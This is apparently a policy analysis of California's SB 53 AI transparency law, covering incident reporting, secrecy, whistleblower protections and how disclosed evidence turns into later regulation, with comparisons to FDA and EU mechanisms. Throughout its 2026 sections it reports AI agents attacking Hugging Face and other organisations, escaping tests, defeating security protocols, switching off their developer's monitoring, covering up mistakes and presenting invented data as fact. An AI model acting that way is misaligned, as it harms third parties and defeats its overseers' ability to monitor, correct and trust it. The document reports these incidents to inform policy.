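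A legislature could make the absence of incident reports more informative by requiring each covered company that had no reportable incidents in a quarter to say so and explain how it had looked for them. SB 53 has no such requirement. A knowingly false statement would probably break the existing ban on misleading claims. A missing summary on internal use is as ambiguous as a missing incident report, since the company may have made no assessment.

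### Reasons for secrecy

The California working group found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development (Swift, 2025, *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*). SB 53 opened some of these areas to officials but kept much of the new information from the public. The legislature's reason was that the reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

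The danger of misuse is a strong reason to withhold some details. Publishing a test transcript that explains how to make a pathogen could help an attacker, and the danger would not go away after a few months. Companies can usually fix security flaws, after which there is less need for secrecy. Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold training methods but a poor reason to withhold the number of times a company lost control of a model. CalMatters notes that companies commonly use trade secrecy to avoid sharing information about their models.

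Secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. Reed and colleagues could show that OpenAI's virology scores hid a difference between two models only because the company had published them. If California's emergency office misreads a confidential report, no outside virologist or security researcher will be able to point out the error. The office can send incident reports to legislators, but few legislators could check the technical details.

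The yearly summary must be anonymous, so it may not help researchers much. So few companies are covered that officials might leave out any detail that could identify one, and researchers would need such details to understand the cause.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state's November proposals include licensed outside organisations that would give regulators unredacted findings. That would help officials more than independent researchers. A state could also give approved researchers confidential access, or publish a full account of each incident once the company has fixed the flaw. Counts, dates and general causes seem safe enough to publish much sooner, but there is a much stronger case for keeping test transcripts secret.

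### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal facts that their company has decided not to collect or report, which makes them one of the few sources that developers do not control. Because California has no routine audits, it relies heavily on employees, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out. But they cannot report dangers that nobody has noticed, and SB 53's special whistleblower protections apply only at frontier developers.

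California law protects some employees more than others. Suppose a new model could help someone build a chemical weapon, the managers have ignored warnings, and the company has broken no law. A "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may tell the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. An engineer who works on billing has no such protection. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer too if the company had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework. A contractor testing the model would probably have no protection in either case, although LawAI thinks some long-term contractors could argue in court that they count as employees.

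It is unclear how many employees the whistleblower provisions cover. They define critical safety incidents slightly more broadly than the reporting rules do, and include theft of model weights that causes only property damage. LawAI therefore suggests that anyone working on information security might qualify, but a court could limit coverage to a small safety team.

Legislators narrowed these protections late in the process. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described a July version that protected both contractors and employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also included board members and corporate officers, and amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines. The governor's working group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored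 the bill, defended the narrower version as a compromise. Companies feared that employees would reveal trade secrets or use the protections unfairly, and he thought this risk would grow as more people were protected.

The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report before anyone is hurt and does not have to prove that a catastrophe would follow. The San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far in presenting the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, as did Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy in saying a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Rosenberg is right, though, that the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is hard to judge in advance. An employee who expected 30 deaths could not rely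 on this protection, and uncertainty about the number might keep others quiet.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the law's secure reporting channel and the duty to tell employees their rights. Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to LawAI, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more.

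Little is publicly known about how employees have used these protections. Their reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general does not have to produce the first anonymised summary until 2027. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to send confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. In California, the governor's panel wants to extend protection to contractors and former employees.

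SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. So if OpenAI dismissed two employees in October over their contact with outside evaluators, which it disputes, SB 53 probably did not protect that contact.

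## How disclosed evidence becomes later regulation

Evidence from reports, evaluators and employees changes a rule only if somebody with power over the rule acts on it. A legislature that writes a disclosure law can decide in advance who must look at the evidence, what they must do with it and by when. It can also decide what happens if they do nothing, which is usually that the old rule stays in place.

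### How drug side-effect reports change rules

American drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, the same period that SB 53 allows for critical safety incidents. A single patient is enough to trigger a report. Doctors and patients can also send reports voluntarily, and the agency receives more than a million a year. Like pilots' reports to NASA, these reports cannot show how common a problem is, but they help officials decide what to investigate.

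In 1990 doctors published the case of a 39-year-old woman who kept fainting because of a dangerous heart rhythm. She had been taking terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug sold as Seldane, with the antifungal drug ketoconazole. The FDA received reports of similar cases. Researchers found that the liver normally turns terfenadine into a harmless form, but ketoconazole blocks the enzyme that does this, and the unconverted drug disturbs the heart's electrical cycle.

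In 1992 the manufacturer of Seldane added a prominent warning to the drug's label. The FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of Seldane in January 1997, after a safer version came on the market, and the manufacturer stopped selling Seldane early the next year. Several other drugs turned out to affect the heart in the same way. In 2005 the FDA adopted an international guideline under which companies test nearly every new drug for this effect before approval.

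Reports about one drug, Seldane, had helped to create a routine test for future drugs. The process took 15 years, and Seldane stayed on sale for about half of that time. The FDA could act at each step because it receives the reports, employs people who can interpret them and has power over the product. Since 2007 it has had to publish a list of possible safety problems every quarter. If it tells a company that a label needs to change, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed.

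In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the Department of Technology advises on definitions, and the attorney general can sue. Only the Legislature can widen the list of reportable incidents.

### Who must act, and by when

The table compares ways of turning evidence into rules, with an example of each.

| Mechanism | Who must act | On what evidence | By when | If nobody acts |
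|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly incident summary (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents it has reviewed, combined and anonymised | 1 January 2027, then yearly | The Legislature gets no summary |
| Yearly advice on definitions (California) | Department of Technology | Recent developments, outside standards, comments from interested groups | 1 January 2027, then yearly | The definitions stay the same |
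| Expert recommendations (California) | Two state agencies, with experts | Whatever they consider relevant | 16 November 2026 | The law stays the same |
| Review clause (EU) | European Commission | Experience with the AI Act | Yearly for some lists; 2028 and 2029 for wider reviews | The act stays the same |
| Power to change a threshold (EU) | Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | Technological developments | No fixed date | The threshold stays the same |
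| Update to a code of practice (EU) | AI Office, with companies and experts | Signatories' reports, new technical standards | No fixed date | The old code stays in use |
| Trigger fixed in advance (US food additives) | FDA | A finding that an additive causes cancer | Once the finding is made | The FDA breaks the law |
| Expiry date (US Senate bill) | Congress | Test results and yearly plans | Seven years after enactment | The programme ends |
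| Copying between states | Another legislature | Any, or none | No fixed date | No new law |

Most of these mechanisms oblige someone to write a document. Few oblige anyone to decide what to do about it.

### California's summaries and recommendations

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, lists the first incident summary as due on 1 January 2027 and gives no end date. The summary also goes to the governor. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, it covers incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the previous summary. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public, and it has no deadline for its reviews. A report that arrives in December could therefore miss the January summary,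 and a report from the public might never appear in any summary.

The Department of Technology's first recommendations, on which models and companies the law should cover, are due on the same day. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that they will be covered, and it must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purpose. But the yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the attack on Hugging Face called into question.

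The Legislature is not required to respond to either document. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final version leaves any change to legislators.

That makes updates slow. Suppose the department recommends in December 2026 that the law cover models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, because that is now enough to produce some dangerous ability. A legislator introduces a bill early in 2027, the governor signs it in the autumn, and it takes effect in January 2028. If the computing needed for that ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier example, about 10^25 operations will be enough by then, and the new threshold will already be too high.

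### When experts recommend changes

Evidence has become law fastest in California when an expert panel wrote a report and a legislator was ready to use it. Governor Newsom's first working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Twenty-two days later, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that drew on its recommendations, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill in September. No statute required these steps, but Newsom had asked for the report and Wiener already had a bill before the Legislature.

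In September 2026 Newsom used the same method with a deadline. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services had until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They finished on time. Newsom also brought forward work on two laws he had just signed. The state must now publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and complete the main work on its register of AI auditors by 1 December 2027. A governor can speed up the use of existing powers but needs the Legislature for new ones.

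Expert recommendations depend heavily on who the experts are. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four advisers in 2026, had long argued for licensed private bodies that check AI companies on the government's behalf. The resulting report recommends licensed verification organisations. The idea predates the incidents of 2026, though they may well have strengthened the case for it.

### Reviews and updates in the European Union

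The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a timetable for its own review. Each year the European Commission must consider whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. By August 2028 it must evaluate, among other things, how well the supervision system works. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole act to the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission has to propose amendments only "if necessary", and the Parliament and the member states must agree to them.

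The rules on the most capable models can change faster. The Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three. In California, by contrast, an update requires legislators to act. The Commission has no fixed date for reconsidering the threshold, so it could still leave an outdated one in place.

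Updating the Code of Practice does not require a vote in the Parliament. The act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of such codes, especially as technical standards develop. Signatories report to the office on how they carry out their commitments and send it their full safety frameworks and model reports. If ten reports showed that companies measured cyber risk in incompatible ways, the people who had read them could help rewrite the Code. The public could see the new text but not most of the evidence behind it. Companies could also refuse to sign a stricter version, as Meta refused to sign the first one.

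### Fixed triggers and expiry dates

In 1958 Congress tried an automatic trigger for food regulation, the Delaney Clause, which barred the FDA from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten large amounts of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and the FDA moved to ban it. Dieters, people with diabetes and drinks companies objected. Congress suspended the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

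The trigger worked as designed, but the evidence was misleading, and legislators abandoned the rule they had bound themselves to as soon as the result was unpopular. A law that banned AI models above a fixed score on one test would have the same weakness. A smaller automatic consequence might last longer. For example, a law could require the state to publish a response within 90 days of receiving three incident reports with the same cause, without specifying in advance what the response should be.

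California's November recommendations would, according to UA.News, let officials order a company to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The company could challenge the order in court. After every such order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. SB 53 imposes no comparable duty after an incident report.

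The main federal proposal for gathering evidence is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on what the programme had learned, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

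The bill goes further than SB 53 because the government would run tests as well as receive reports, and the officials who ran the tests would have to propose a law. But it had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Newsom was still complaining about a lack of federal AI rules, CalMatters reports.

An expiry date forces legislators to act only if enough of them want to keep the law. The FDA's power to charge drug companies fees was due to expire in the autumn of 2007, and the agency relied on the fees to pay its reviewers, so Congress had to pass a bill. Legislators who wanted stronger safety powers after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn over heart attacks and strokes added them to that bill, which gave the FDA its current power to order label changes. An AI testing programme might have fewer supporters, and companies that disliked it could wait for it to lapse.

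### Copying between states

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will provide real-world evidence for federal policy. So far, other states have mostly copied the text of SB 53 without waiting to see its results. New York's governor signed the first version of that state's act before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois's governor signed that state's act before California had published any incident summary.

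Copying sometimes made the rules weaker. The version of New York's bill that the Future of Privacy Forum compared with California's SB 53 had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. It also banned companies from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final act, which follows SB 53 much more closely, has no such ban.

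Copying also did not allow the states to learn much from one another, because all three count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If New York had made developers report every loss of control while California counted only those that hurt someone, officials could later have compared what each state learned. As it is, none of the three requires reports of losses of control that hurt no one, though New York may be able to correct this first, through its AI office.

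### What changed the law in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, and a series of proposals and laws followed, some of which had little to do with the attack.

Two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents had carried out the attack. Their sponsors must have written most of the text earlier. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September, had been before the Legislature since February 2025, so the attack may have helped them pass but did not inspire them.

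In the recitals of *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, California Governor Newsom wrote that his recent actions "occurred against the backdrop of revelations" about AI. He mentioned apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that had defeated companies' security protocols, sometimes by working together. The order itself was more clearly a response to the Hugging Face attack. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), in Random Lengths News, lists the questions he put to experts, including whether to count "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" as critical safety incidents.

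The public had learned about the breaches from victims, journalists and the companies themselves, not from SB 53's incident reports. Two days before the order, OpenAI had also shared six reports of AI agents that covered up mistakes and presented invented data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), justifies the November recommendations by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

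Confidential reports could have influenced the recommendations without outsiders knowing. The Office of Emergency Services helped prepare the recommendations, and the law lets it pass incident reports to other state agencies. If companies voluntarily reported events below the threshold, the office could have used what it learned, though nobody has said that this happened.

Because SB 53 defined "critical safety incident," an official had to explain in public why the definition did not cover the year's most serious AI incident. Legislators could then see what to amend. Without the law, they would have been arguing about whether to require reports at all.

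### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August, a month after admitting its role in the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, calls the company the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It also wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, but only for conduct that might breach another organisation's defences and reveal its private data.

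OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and its motives for requesting more regulation in 2026 may have been mixed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites one expert's view that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors would find the new safeguards harder to afford. OpenAI said that tighter security had brought great cost and delay to its research. A company that has already paid for safeguards has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too, though the safeguards may still be a good idea.

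The wording would affect what evidence the state gets. OpenAI's proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and probably the agent that reached Australian health data. It would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which apparently involved no breach of security controls, or an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. Most of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control might also fall outside it, depending on how many reached a third party. Newsom's question to the experts was broader, because a loss of control can happen entirely inside a company.

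The November recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. In the Hugging Face case, the shorter deadline would have helped the state very little, because OpenAI went public one day after it says it discovered its role. It would matter more for events such as the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters revealed only in September. If OpenAI knew about the hijacking at the time, officials could have learned of it about four months before the public did under a wider definition and a 48-hour deadline.

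### Old proposals and new evidence

Most of the November recommendations resembled rules that legislators had already considered and dropped, or that Newsom had vetoed. Newsom ordered the work on new safety rules two years after rejecting tougher ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
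|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required | Required, and the state could order a shutdown |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | Throughout training, development and deployment |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Who hires the auditor | The developer | Not applicable | Possibly the state |

Expanding the incident definition to include a loss of control that hurts nobody would restore much of what legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

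New evidence therefore seems to have changed which existing proposals politicians were willing to support, rather than giving them new ones. It also partly met Newsom's 2024 demand for rules based on how AI systems were actually developing, since by the autumn of 2026 he could point to agents breaking into real organisations. But the recommended power to cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors is less connected to those events. Nobody has reported a system doing this without human help, so the proposal rests mainly on forecasts.

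Some recommendations respond to evidence about auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a State Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. No disclosure law had required this testimony.

The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and will probably start writing them before the first incident summary arrives. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. An ordinary bill signed in the autumn of 2027 would take effect in January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack. The Legislature could make a bill take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote.
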